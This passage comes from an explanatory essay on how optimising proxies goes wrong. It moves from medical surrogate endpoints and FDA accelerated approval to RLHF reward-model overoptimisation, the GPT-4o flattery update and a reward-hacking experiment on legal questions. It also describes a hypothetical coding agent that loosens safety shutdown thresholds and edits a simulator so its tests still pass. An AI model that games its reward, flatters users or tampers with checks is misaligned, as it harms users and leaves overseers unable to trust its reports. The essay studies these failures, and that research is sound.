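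Although both changes should have helped patients, the rate of heart attacks, strokes and other major cardiovascular events was 25% higher with torcetrapib, and the death rate was 58% higher. Pfizer halted the trial after an interim analysis showed 82 deaths with torcetrapib and 51 without, according to MDedge.

Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure and aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (American College of Cardiology, 2010) reports that the cause of the deaths remained unknown. It also reports that patients whose systolic pressure rose more were less likely to die than those whose pressure rose less, although higher blood pressure had seemed an obvious explanation. The trial can't show whether raising HDL was useless or whether some other effect of torcetrapib outweighed a real benefit. A large hidden benefit is less likely because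 an earlier study found that the drug didn't slow the build-up of disease in the arteries, despite the expected changes in cholesterol.

Viral load, the amount of HIV in a patient's blood, has been a much better surrogate. Most approval trials for HIV drugs count the patients with fewer than 50 copies of the virus per millilitre (*Resistance Analyses of Integrase Strand Transfer Inhibitors within Phase 3 Clinical Trials*). Researchers can measure the virus in every participant, whereas waiting for illness or death would take many years (*Clinical trial simulation of antiviral drugs*).

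A plausible reason for the difference is that HIV causes the disease, so a drug that stops the virus from multiplying acts on the cause. An extra heartbeat may be only a sign of a damaged heart. But even viral load doesn't measure a drug's side effects, so researchers have to look for those separately.

### Prentice's criteria

In 1989, the year CAST stopped two of its drugs, the statistician Ross Prentice published a formal definition of a valid surrogate. A test of whether a treatment changes the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it changes the true outcome. Let M be the marker, V the outcome and T the treatment (drug or placebo). In simplified form, the criteria that Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, set out are:

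1. The marker predicts the outcome: P(V | M) ≠ P(V).
2. Among patients with the same marker value, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome: P(V | M, T) = P(V | M).
3. Any effect of the treatment on the marker changes the average risk of the outcome.

The hardest requirement to meet is that the marker capture every way a treatment affects survival, including through side effects. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this a very high and probably unrealistic standard.

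It is also hard to confirm, because researchers would have to show that no difference remains, and a single trial is usually too small for that (*How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*). A trial that finds no significant difference may have missed one. Researchers also need to know who lived and who died, which is the information the surrogate was supposed to replace. Even with that information for one drug, the result may not hold for the next, which may have different side effects.

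Passing the test wouldn't prove that the marker causes the outcome either. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that the criteria ignore common causes, such as an underlying illness that affects both the marker and survival. Comparing treated and untreated patients who happen to have the same marker value differs from setting the marker to that value in an experiment.

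### The surrogate paradox

A drug can make survival worse even though it improves a marker associated with better survival. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a standard example.

In an invented example, 400 of 1,000 untreated patients have a harmful marker, and 10% of them die. Of the other 600, 5% die, so there are 70 deaths. A drug clears the marker in 300 patients. If their risk falls to 5%, deaths should drop to 55. But the drug is toxic and kills another 30 people, spread evenly across all the patients, which brings the total to 85.

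| | Death rate with the marker | Death rate without it | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 10% of 400 | 5% of 600 | 70 |
| Drug, as the marker predicts | 10% of 100 | 5% of 900 | 55 |
| Drug, with its toxicity | 13% of 100 | 8% of 900 | 85 |

Even among patients who take the drug, 8% of those without the marker die, compared with 13% of those with it. A doctor who sees patients doing well after their marker clears might therefore credit the drug. The harm appears only when patients who took the drug are compared with people who didn't.

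A trial with about 30 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the marker's fall from 40% of patients to 10%. It would need about 5,000 in each group to have the same chance of detecting the rise in deaths from 7% to 8.5%. Surrogates are attractive because they allow much smaller trials, but a small trial can easily miss the harm.

The result could be worse if the marker is only a sign of the disease. The 300 patients would keep their original 10% risk even after the drug cleared the marker. Deaths would stay at 70 before counting those from toxicity, and reach 100 with them included.

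The paradox can occur even without toxicity. Suppose that clearing the marker in everyone would prevent 40 deaths among younger patients but cause 10 among older ones, for a net saving of 30 lives. A drug that clears it only in older patients would then cause 10 deaths. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) warns that knowing a marker has a beneficial effect on average isn't enough to rule out the paradox.

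*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Patients with better marker values must have better outcomes, the treatment must improve the marker across its whole range, and treated patients must do no worse than untreated patients with the same marker value. These conditions are weaker than Prentice's criteria because they allow the drug to have benefits beyond its effect on the marker. The toxic drug breaks the last condition, since 8% of treated patients without the marker die, compared with 5% of untreated ones, but finding this out requires counting deaths among people taking the drug.

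### Checking a marker across many trials

Researchers now usually judge a surrogate on its record in a set of randomised trials that measured both the marker and the outcome. For each trial i, they estimate the treatment's effect on each, and then fit a line:

effect on V in trial i = a + b × (effect on M in trial i) + error

R², the share of the variation in effects on V that the line explains, shows how well the effect on the marker predicts the effect on V. In *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) call this trial-level surrogacy. They contrast it with patient-level surrogacy, which means only that patients with better marker values tend to do better.

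In breast cancer, a marker that predicts how patients fare has been a poor guide to how much a treatment helps them. Some patients take drugs before surgery, and if the surgeon then finds no cancer left, they are said to have had a pathological complete response. Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with a complete response had less than half the rate of relapse, death and similar events (a hazard ratio of 0.44). Yet the trial-level R² was 0.03, meaning that a treatment's effect on the rate of complete responses barely predicted its effect on later events.

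One possible reason is that patients with less aggressive tumours are likely to do well on both measures, whatever treatment they get. Another is that doctors act on the marker by giving stronger drugs after surgery to patients who still have cancer. Those patients may then catch up, which shrinks the difference in survival between the original treatments. This can happen even if the marker lies directly on the path from treatment to survival.

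Other markers are much better surrogates. Across trials of drugs given after surgery for HER2-positive breast cancer, treatment effects on the time until a patient relapses or dies predicted effects on overall survival with an R² of 0.85. It takes about 13 years for 20% of these patients to die, but only six for 20% to relapse or die, so the surrogate could halve the length of a trial.

A marker can also become worse at predicting survival over time. In advanced colorectal cancer, progression-free survival (the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies) had a trial-level R² of 0.98 with overall survival when doctors had few follow-up drugs to offer. A later analysis of 22 trials found an R² of 0.46. Buyse's team suggests that better follow-up treatments weakened the link.

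If the record is strong enough, statisticians can calculate a surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the marker that would let them conclude the outcome will improve too. But this assumes the next drug will behave like the earlier ones. The cholesterol drug torcetrapib worked in a new way, so trials of older cholesterol drugs could not reveal its side effects.

### The surrogate index

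A single marker often misses some of the ways in which a treatment works. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-term measures into one prediction of the long-term outcome. Their method uses two sets of data. An experiment records the treatment and the short-term measures, but not the outcome. A separate set of records covers the short-term measures and the outcome, but not the treatment. From those records, the researchers estimate

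μ(m, x) = E[V | M = m, X = x]

where M is now a list of short-term measures and X is what they knew about each person beforehand. They calculate μ for everyone in the experiment and compare its average in the treated and untreated groups.

In the invented example, an index that used only the marker would predict that 5.5% of patients die with the drug and 7% without it, making a harmful drug look beneficial. Suppose the drug's toxicity kills by causing kidney failure, which appears within weeks in 60 of the 1,000 treated patients and raises their risk of death by 50 percentage points. An index that included kidney failure could predict the extra 30 deaths, provided the records contained enough people with kidney failure and their risk of death was similar to that of the treated patients.

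The method requires three assumptions. First, the experiment must compare comparable groups, which random assignment ensures. Second, the short-term measures together must meet Prentice's demanding condition, so that the treatment affects the outcome only through them. Third, people with the same short-term measures and background must have the same average outcome in the records as in the experiment. Neither dataset contains both the treatment and the outcome, and Athey and colleagues prove that the data can't show whether the three assumptions hold. An unrecorded common cause of the short-term measures and the outcome can also bias the result. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) tries to correct this bias with further measurements.

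Athey's team tested the index on a job-training programme in California whose long-term results they already had. They hid the later outcomes in Riverside and predicted them using records from three other places, without information on who had received training there. With six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments, their estimate came close to the programme's real effect on employment over nine years. Its standard error was 35% smaller than that of the estimate based on actual outcomes, because the index leaves out variation in later employment that can't be predicted from the early data.

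This test was favourable because all four places ran the same state programme, and early employment is much more closely related to later employment than extra heartbeats are to death. The researchers propose a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) similarly treats an index as a candidate surrogate in medicine and checks it across trials.

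Companies that test changes to their websites can run such checks more easily. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) describes Zhang and colleagues' evaluation of 200 experiments at Netflix. Predictions from 14 days of data were consistent with results after 63 days in 95% of cases. When the predictions favoured launching a change, they were right 79% of the time, so about one in five of those launches would have been a mistake.

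### Approval before the outcome is known

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created its accelerated approval programme in 1992, partly in response to patients who wanted faster access to drugs. The programme lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a surrogate that the FDA considers "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. The FDA converts the approval to a regular one if the trial succeeds and may withdraw it if the trial fails.

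This standard is much lower than proof that the surrogate works across trials. The FDA accepts pathological complete response for accelerated approval in breast cancer, despite the R² of 0.03, but requires long-term evidence for regular approval.

Most of the recent accelerated approvals have been for cancer drugs, and each approval covers one drug for one use. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) followed approvals from 1992 to 2022. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) studied a more recent group, and the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR, 2024) reported on approvals with more than five years of follow-up.

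| Source | Approvals | Converted to regular approval | Evidence of benefit to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tibau and colleagues | 166 (1992–2022) | 102 (61%) | Longer survival in 34 of the 102 converted |
| Naci and colleagues | 90 (2012–2020) | 51 (57%) | Longer survival in 27 of all 90 |
| AACR | 46 (2013–2017) | 63% | Clinical benefit in 43% |

Conversion is a poor measure of whether a drug helps people live longer. Of the 90 approvals in Naci's sample, the FDA converted 51, and 26 of those conversions again relied on surrogate endpoints. It withdrew another 16, and 23 were still waiting for confirmatory results in November 2024. Trials had found no survival benefit for 30 of the 90 and had not settled the question for another 33, so a lack of proof does not always mean that a drug has failed.

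Surrogates are now common outside the accelerated programme too. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports a study by Shkabari and colleagues of 385 approvals of adult cancer drugs. Between 2006–2010 and 2021–2025, the share that used overall survival as the main endpoint fell from 40% to 18.7%, while the share that used response rate, which measures how many patients' tumours shrink, rose from 10% to 42.6%. Most approvals that relied on surrogates in recent years were regular ones, which don't require a confirmatory trial as accelerated approvals do.

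### Speed against certainty

Patients with a year or two to live can't wait for a long survival trial, and accelerated approval has brought important drugs to market about three years sooner. Naci's team estimates that early access gave older Americans on Medicare 76,164 extra years of life between 2012 and 2022. That averages about five months for each of the 178,708 people treated.

But three drug uses, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, produced 68% of the gain. More than half the patients took drugs for uses with no proven survival benefit, and the estimates for four of the 90 uses showed a loss of life. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or $263,371 for each year of life gained. The cost per year gained ranged from about $26,000 for melanoma to $4.5 million for breast cancer. American assessors commonly consider $100,000 to $150,000 reasonable for a year in good health. The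 model counted no gain where survival data were missing, so it may understate the benefit, but it also left out side effects that make patients' lives worse without shortening them.

One reasonable defence of surrogates is that patients value more than survival. Delaying a tumour's growth may spare someone pain even if they die no later. But companies seldom collect the evidence for this. Only 35 of the 102 confirmatory trials that Tibau and Hwang's team studied reported on quality of life, and 14 of those found an improvement.

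Survival benefits may also take longer to appear. Tibau, Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing outcomes emerging after conversion to regular approval for cancer drug indications*, checked this for 77 converted approvals. When the FDA converted them, 25 had evidence of longer survival. Over a median of five more years, such evidence emerged for only seven of the other 52. Some of the remaining drugs may still work, since patients in the comparison group often get other effective drugs later, which makes a difference in survival harder to detect.

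Faster confirmatory trials would reduce the conflict between speed and certainty. Conversion to regular approval took a median of 2.8 years when the confirmatory trial had begun before accelerated approval, and 5.6 years when it hadn't. Companies may start trials sooner for their most promising drugs, so an early start may not explain the whole difference. Since December 2022, the FDA has been able to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

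A strict deadline would probably do little harm to the best drugs, since those that lengthened survival took a median of 2.2 years to reach regular approval, compared with 3.7 for the others. It would be riskier for slow-growing cancers, where trials might need a decade to show that a good drug saves lives. When Naci and colleagues also modelled early access that lasted only 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, the cost of each year of life gained fell by about a third, to $178,728.

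## How far a proxy can be pushed

A training algorithm can keep raising its proxy for as long as its operators let it run, whereas a drug changes a marker by a limited amount. The operators therefore need to know how the goal changes as the proxy rises. In the multitask model, a teacher who cares only about the test score moves all ten hours to tested skills. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a more general version of this result.

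### Features the proxy leaves out

In this model, a state of the world is a list of features, and more of each feature is better. The goal V depends on all the features, while the proxy M depends on only some. Resources are limited, so only states with cost C ≤ 0 are possible, and more of any feature raises C. Each feature also has a minimum value.

Suppose an optimiser raises M as far as it will go, and the world settles into a final state. The theorem says that every unmentioned feature, meaning every feature that doesn't enter M, is then at its lowest possible value. The proof is short:

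1. Suppose some unmentioned feature is still above its minimum.
2. Lowering it slightly leaves M unchanged and frees some resources.
3. Spending those resources on a feature that M does track raises M.
4. So M was not yet at its maximum, which contradicts the starting assumption.

The argument doesn't depend on how the optimiser works. It also doesn't depend on how much people value the unmentioned feature, because the optimiser never takes that value into account.

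Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The goal is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers use revenue plus engagement quality as their proxy.

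If no feature can fall below zero, the final states are easy to calculate. In the table, the proxy is the sum of the features it tracks.

| Features in the proxy | Final level of each tracked feature | Final value of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 20.0 |

Suppose the site starts with 3 each for revenue and engagement and 6 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 18. Any proxy that omits even one feature then leaves the site with a total below 18. If the site had started at 16, a proxy with three features would have raised the total.

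The theorem applies only when features compete for resources, which is often but not always realistic. If reading practice also makes history easier to learn, a school that maximises reading scores has no reason to reduce history to its minimum. The optimiser must also optimise only M, a condition that training algorithms meet more closely than most teachers do.

### A worked example

Driving a feature to its minimum isn't always bad, since the feature may matter very little. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, asks when it is bad, and uses an example with only two features, happiness x and beauty y. Neither can fall below zero, and

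V = x + y

M = x

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Each extra unit of a feature doubles the resources that feature requires, so a balanced mixture uses the fewest resources for a given V. The best state has x = y = 3.32, which gives V = 6.64. An optimiser that maximises only x ends with y = 0 and 2^x = 19, so x and V are both about 4.25.

The table shows one path starting at (3, 3), on the assumption that the optimiser uses up spare resources before cutting beauty, and then cuts only as much beauty as it has to.

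| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | V |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

The goal rises at first because the starting point left some resources unused, but it is back to its starting value by the time happiness reaches 4. At that point, a further small gain in happiness reduces beauty by four times as much, and near the end by nineteen times as much. Most of the damage therefore comes from the last quarter of a unit of happiness.

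When the same optimiser starts from (2, 2), V is initially 4. It can rise to 6 if happiness increases to 4 while beauty stays at 2, and then falls to 4.25. The final state is slightly better than the initial one, but far from the best.

### When maximising the proxy does harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own condition for harm is compactness. A set of states is compact if it includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. They require that, for any level of V, the states that stay within the resource limit and reach at least that level form a compact set. The features' minimums don't restrict this set. Loosely, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually run out of resources or push V below that level.

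They prove that under this condition, maximising the proxy will eventually push V below any given value, provided that an unmentioned feature can fall far enough. If beauty could fall to −5 in Neth's example, the optimiser would give up five units of beauty to raise happiness from 4.25 to 4.32, and V would end at −0.68.

One of Neth's two objections is that the harm depends on how far the unmentioned features can fall. Neth's example meets the compactness condition, yet an optimiser that starts at (2, 2) leaves the world better off, because beauty can't go below zero. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one referee had similarly read the theorem as roughly a proof that an optimal agent does arbitrarily badly if some part of the space is arbitrarily bad.

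The other objection is that the condition excludes reasonable goals. Suppose V is 1/(1 + e^−(x + y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. It ranks states as x + y does, so the optimiser still moves from (3, 3) to a worse state. But every feasible state now has a V above zero, and if we ignore the minimums, those states extend without limit towards lower x and y. The set therefore isn't compact, and the theorem about unlimited harm doesn't apply. Proxies can still fail when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

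Neth proposes two conditions in its place:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every possible state where V is highest, at least one unmentioned feature is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance:** at the start, some unmentioned feature is above its minimum, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the start.

Under Minimal Balance, maximising the proxy can't produce the best state, because it drives every unmentioned feature to its minimum. Under Actual Balance, maximising it leads to a worse state than doing nothing would. In the example, the best state without any beauty has a V of 4.25, so Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) and fails at (2, 2). Minimal Balance holds at both points.

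The new conditions also assume less about how precisely people can measure value. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance depends only on how states rank from worse to better. Compactness, by contrast, can fail just from rescaling V, as the last example showed.

Neth also measures the loss from maximising the proxy. Starting from (3, 3), the true goal's value ends up 1.75 lower than if things were left alone (6 − 4.25) and 2.40 lower than in the best possible state (6.64 − 4.25). Finding and maximising the true goal is therefore better than maximising the proxy if it sacrifices less than 2.40 in value.

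Actual Balance nearly assumes its conclusion. The theorem already shows that the unmentioned feature ends at its minimum, and the condition adds that this would be worse than the present. Still, it replaces a technical question about compact sets with one that people can discuss. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. Its members can ask whether they would be worse off than today if their papers had no significance at all, however many they published, and most would probably say yes.

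The results cover some proxies that aren't part of the goal. Neth's version of the theorem requires the proxy M to rise with the features it tracks, but the goal V doesn't have to depend on those features. If a health system's only goal were to avoid illness, and it maximised something merely correlated with that, the optimiser would still sacrifice whatever the proxy didn't measure.

The theorems describe where optimisation ends. They don't show how quickly V falls or whether it rises first, and a real optimiser may stop long before the end. In the table above, an optimiser that stopped when happiness reached 3.58 would have improved the world. Neth's model also leaves out uncertainty and other people's reactions. Finding out how far a particular proxy can safely be pushed requires measuring the goal as the proxy rises, which researchers have done with AI systems.

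### Training an AI system on human approval

No formula can score whether a chatbot's answer is helpful. Developers therefore train a second program, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and use its score as the proxy. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, set out the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Together with an initial stage of imitation, it has four steps:

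1. Developers take a language model and train it to imitate good answers written by people.
2. The model writes pairs of answers to the same prompts, and people choose the better answer in each pair.
3. Developers train the reward model to give the chosen answers higher scores.
4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

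In step 3, the reward model turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r is the score. If A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 73%, and a two-point lead makes it 88%. Training minimises the logistic loss, where the margin is the chosen answer's score minus the other's. The label is the answer someone chose, which may not be the better one.

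In step 4, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

average reward − β × KL

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the new model's probabilities for its answers differ from the original model's, and it is zero if they are the same. Penalizing this divergence helps because the reward model learned from answers that resembled the original model's, so its scores are less reliable for very different ones.

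Some developers replace the human judges with another AI system that compares answers, so the proxy inherits that system's blind spots. For mathematics and programming, they can instead check the final result automatically. Wang and colleagues warn that the problem remains, because a checker that looks only at the result gives the same score to a sound argument and to a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

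### Where the goal peaks

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far developers could optimize answers against a reward model before the answers got worse. Paying people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable settings) replaced them, and its score served as the "gold" reward. The proxies were smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, trained on 100,000 pairs of answers that the 6-billion-parameter model had labelled.

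They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning (as in step 4, but mostly without the KL penalty) or best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the language model generates n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. As optimisation continued, the gold reward rose and then fell. Optimising a proxy past that peak is called overoptimisation.

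Let d be the square root of KL, a measure of how far the model has moved. The gold reward, measured from its starting level, closely followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here log is the natural logarithm, and α and β are constants that differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. (This β is not the weight on the KL penalty.) Roughly, α is how fast the goal improves at first and β is how strongly further optimisation works against it. The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero:

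| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Goal at the peak | α²/(4β) | β·e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | α/β | e^(α/β) |

For example, with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, the gain on the goal peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5. Since KL for this method is log n − (n − 1)/n, reaching that peak means picking the best of about 1,400 answers. The gain would disappear at a d of 5, but getting there would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. Best-of-n is therefore fairly safe in practice, partly because it searches so inefficiently.

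Reinforcement learning has no such natural limit. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the goal peaks at 1.79 when d is 4.5 and falls back to its starting value when d is 12.2. If a better reward model halved β, the peak would be about twelve times as far out, compared with twice as far for best-of-n. These figures depend on the formula continuing to hold at such distances, and it already fails very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

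Gao and colleagues chose their formula for the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt. They then used it to predict the results for up to 60,000, and the prediction was accurate.

Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so they remained better proxies under heavy optimisation. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance. The KL penalty made training settle earlier but did not improve the gold reward at any given distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

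Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall in gold reward, because with such errors the gold reward would keep rising with the proxy, as intelligence does with grades. Heavy-tailed errors could cancel the gain, though Kwa and colleagues found little sign of them in the reward models they examined. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping.

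These experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation. Gao and colleagues thought such models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, so they advised caution about applying the curves to more capable systems. A later study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found that overoptimisation also occurs in newer methods that learn from people's choices without a separate reward model, and that the reinforcement-learning curve fits these methods too. Correcting for length didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse. The study judged answers by how often GPT-4 preferred them to human-written ones, so its measure of the goal was also a proxy.

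### The GPT-4o update

Gao's team defined the goal as a high score from the gold model, so their experiments couldn't show what happens when people's approval differs from their interests. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The updated model also encouraged impulsive decisions and reinforced users' anger and doubts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

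That May, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, so a model can get higher ratings by telling them what they want to hear. Predicting their ratings more accurately would not have fixed this, just as a better forecast of medical costs would not have been a better measure of illness.

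OpenAI's checks before the release had also relied on proxies. Results on its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. The case shows that user approval can be a poor check on a model trained on such approval, but not how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up ratings, because the update included several changes at once.

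### Answers that look like a lawyer's

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) deliberately used a bad proxy. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions with known answers. The proxy score was based on counts of citations, legal jargon and words, weighted 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, and didn't depend on whether the answer was right. The model wrote eight responses to each question, and training made those with above-average scores more likely.

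During training, the proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to +1.7. Sahoo and Shenk also tracked a "true" reward, which was +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. This true reward stayed near zero throughout.

The table shows a collapse that isn't visible in that flat line. It covers 320 questions that the model hadn't seen in training, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

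| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 160 | 23 |
| Wrong answers | 128 | 12 |
| No answer in the required form | 32 | 285 |
| Average true reward | +0.10 | +0.03 |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

The model had almost stopped answering, so a user who needed an answer would have got one only about a tenth of the time. The true reward barely moved because the model had started with nearly as many wrong answers as right ones, and both largely disappeared. Someone who watched only the true reward might have concluded that training had done little harm.

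The main cause seems to have been length. Each response could have at most 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and the answer was supposed to come at the end. The proxy kept rewarding length past that limit, so responses grew until they reached it and the answer was often cut off.

This is close to what the theorem on unmentioned features predicts. The 256 tokens are the limited resource, the final answer is a feature that the proxy doesn't mention, and every token used for the answer is unavailable for something the proxy rewards. Without the limit, the model could have added an answer to a long response without lowering its score. Sahoo and Shenk prove that never answering is an optimal response to such a proxy, but in the simplest case a response of the same length and style that includes an answer scores equally well.

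It isn't clear whether the model also learned to avoid committing to an answer. It got 66% of the 35 questions it still answered right, compared with 56% before training, which might suggest that it could reason as well as before. But on another set of 84 questions, it answered only five and got one right. Running the trained model with a higher token limit would help settle this, but Sahoo and Shenk leave that to future work.

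A simple program found 12 case names in the trained model's responses to the 84 questions. All 12 passed a check that they were formatted as case names. One name, *Boxx v. Long*, appeared five times, and another resembled a famous Supreme Court case with part of the name changed. Only a search of a legal database could show which of the cited cases existed.

Sahoo and Shenk designed a score to detect lawyerly style, but it also failed as a warning. The score depended almost entirely on length, so after training nearly every response scored close to the maximum, whether it was right or wrong. A monitor that uses the same features as the proxy stops being informative when the proxy is optimised.

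The experiment shows that performance on the goal can fall without rising first. On the set of 84 questions, accuracy dropped from 50% to 33% between the 15th and 45th of 476 training steps, while the proxy was already rising. But the experiment used one model, one training run and a proxy that no careful developer would choose, so it doesn't show how often reward models based on human judgements fail this way.

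### When a weaker optimiser does better

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves two theorems about an AI agent that pursues a fixed objective based on outcomes. One is a warning about very capable agents, and the other is that a less capable agent can get some benefit from an imperfect proxy.

Marklund and colleagues warn about how much information a proxy must contain. Suppose that most possible outcomes would be terrible, but that an agent with no knowledge would probably do nothing important. A robot that moves at random falls over, whereas a very capable robot that maximises an arbitrary objective might rearrange the world. Their more realistic example is a coding agent that an electricity company rewards for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. The agent loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then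 changes the simulator so that the tests still pass.

The theorem gives a minimum number of bits of information about the goal that the proxy must carry for a fully capable agent to stay above a chosen safety level. This minimum is 1/p multiplied by a factor that grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. Here p is the highest chance, averaged over the environments the agent might face, that the agent could bring about any particular outcome. If p is tiny, the designers have to specify which of very many outcomes are acceptable, because they can't know which ones the agent will be able to reach.

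Marklund and colleagues suggest that this could require millions or billions of terabytes, but the amount depends heavily on the assumed values. Suppose that p is one in a million, the safety level is 0.5 on a scale with a maximum of 1, and the benchmark for an arbitrary objective (its average value plus half a standard deviation) is 0.01. The minimum is then about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. It reaches millions of terabytes only if acceptable outcomes are so rare that identifying even one takes terabytes. The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second version allows groups of outcomes with equal value, but learning one group's value still reveals nothing about another's.

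Their more hopeful theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, starts with the plans that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the goal. The agent chooses among these plans at random, with probabilities that maximise

λ × (average proxy reward) − KL

where KL measures how far the probabilities have moved from an equal chance for each plan. The number λ is the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the agent ignores the proxy, and as λ grows it concentrates on the plans with the highest proxy reward. The theorem says that, however little information about the goal the designers can convey, some proxy and some positive λ give a better average result than λ = 0. The only substantial condition is that some of the starting plans are sometimes really better than others.

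The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple of the true reward plus independent random noise. Under light optimisation, the noise is as likely to raise the score of a bad plan as that of a good one, but the small contribution from the true reward gives good plans higher scores on average, so the average result improves at first.

Optimizing a proxy can bring only a tiny gain. Suppose there are 1,000 plans, and nobody knows which plan leads to which outcome. Of these, 900 lead to the same harmless outcome, worth 0.5. The other 100 each lead to a different drastic outcome, of which 10 are worth 1 and 90 are worth 0. A random choice is worth 0.46 on average. Each outcome has a proxy reward equal to its true value plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 5. An agent that picks the highest proxy reward gets about 0.16 on average, because most of the outcomes that could have the highest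 proxy reward are worth 0. At the best possible optimization pressure, the average rises only from 0.4600 to about 0.4602, and doubling that pressure cancels the gain.

The theorem doesn't give the best pressure. It also assumes a finite number of plans and outcomes, which is a minor restriction. A more serious limitation is that it proves only that a suitable proxy exists. The proof constructs this proxy from the true reward, which designers don't have, and gives it errors unrelated to anything in the world. Real proxies have systematic errors, such as scoring long or flattering answers too highly.

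For a real proxy, the initial effect of optimization depends on the covariance between M and V among the plans the agent starts with. Light optimization helps if plans with higher proxy rewards tend to be better. If those plans tend to be worse, even the lightest optimization does harm, and limiting the agent's capability only limits the damage. Developers can estimate this covariance before training by scoring a sample of the original model's answers on both the proxy and the best available measure of the goal. In Sahoo and Shenk's experiment, the original model's more lawyerly answers were slightly less likely to be correct.

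## Ways to limit the damage

Most repairs address only one or two of the ways a proxy can fail. A spot check that catches forged records can't correct a label that is biased even when everyone reports honestly, and a better label won't stop a school from drilling for the test. Nearly every repair also requires some information about the goal, and people use proxies because they lack that information.

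### Choosing a closer label

If the proxy is biased from the start, the most direct fix is to train on something closer to the goal, as Obermeyer's team did when they replaced cost with illness. Mullainathan discusses that case alongside one about knee pain, in which a new label revealed a flaw in the measure doctors used.

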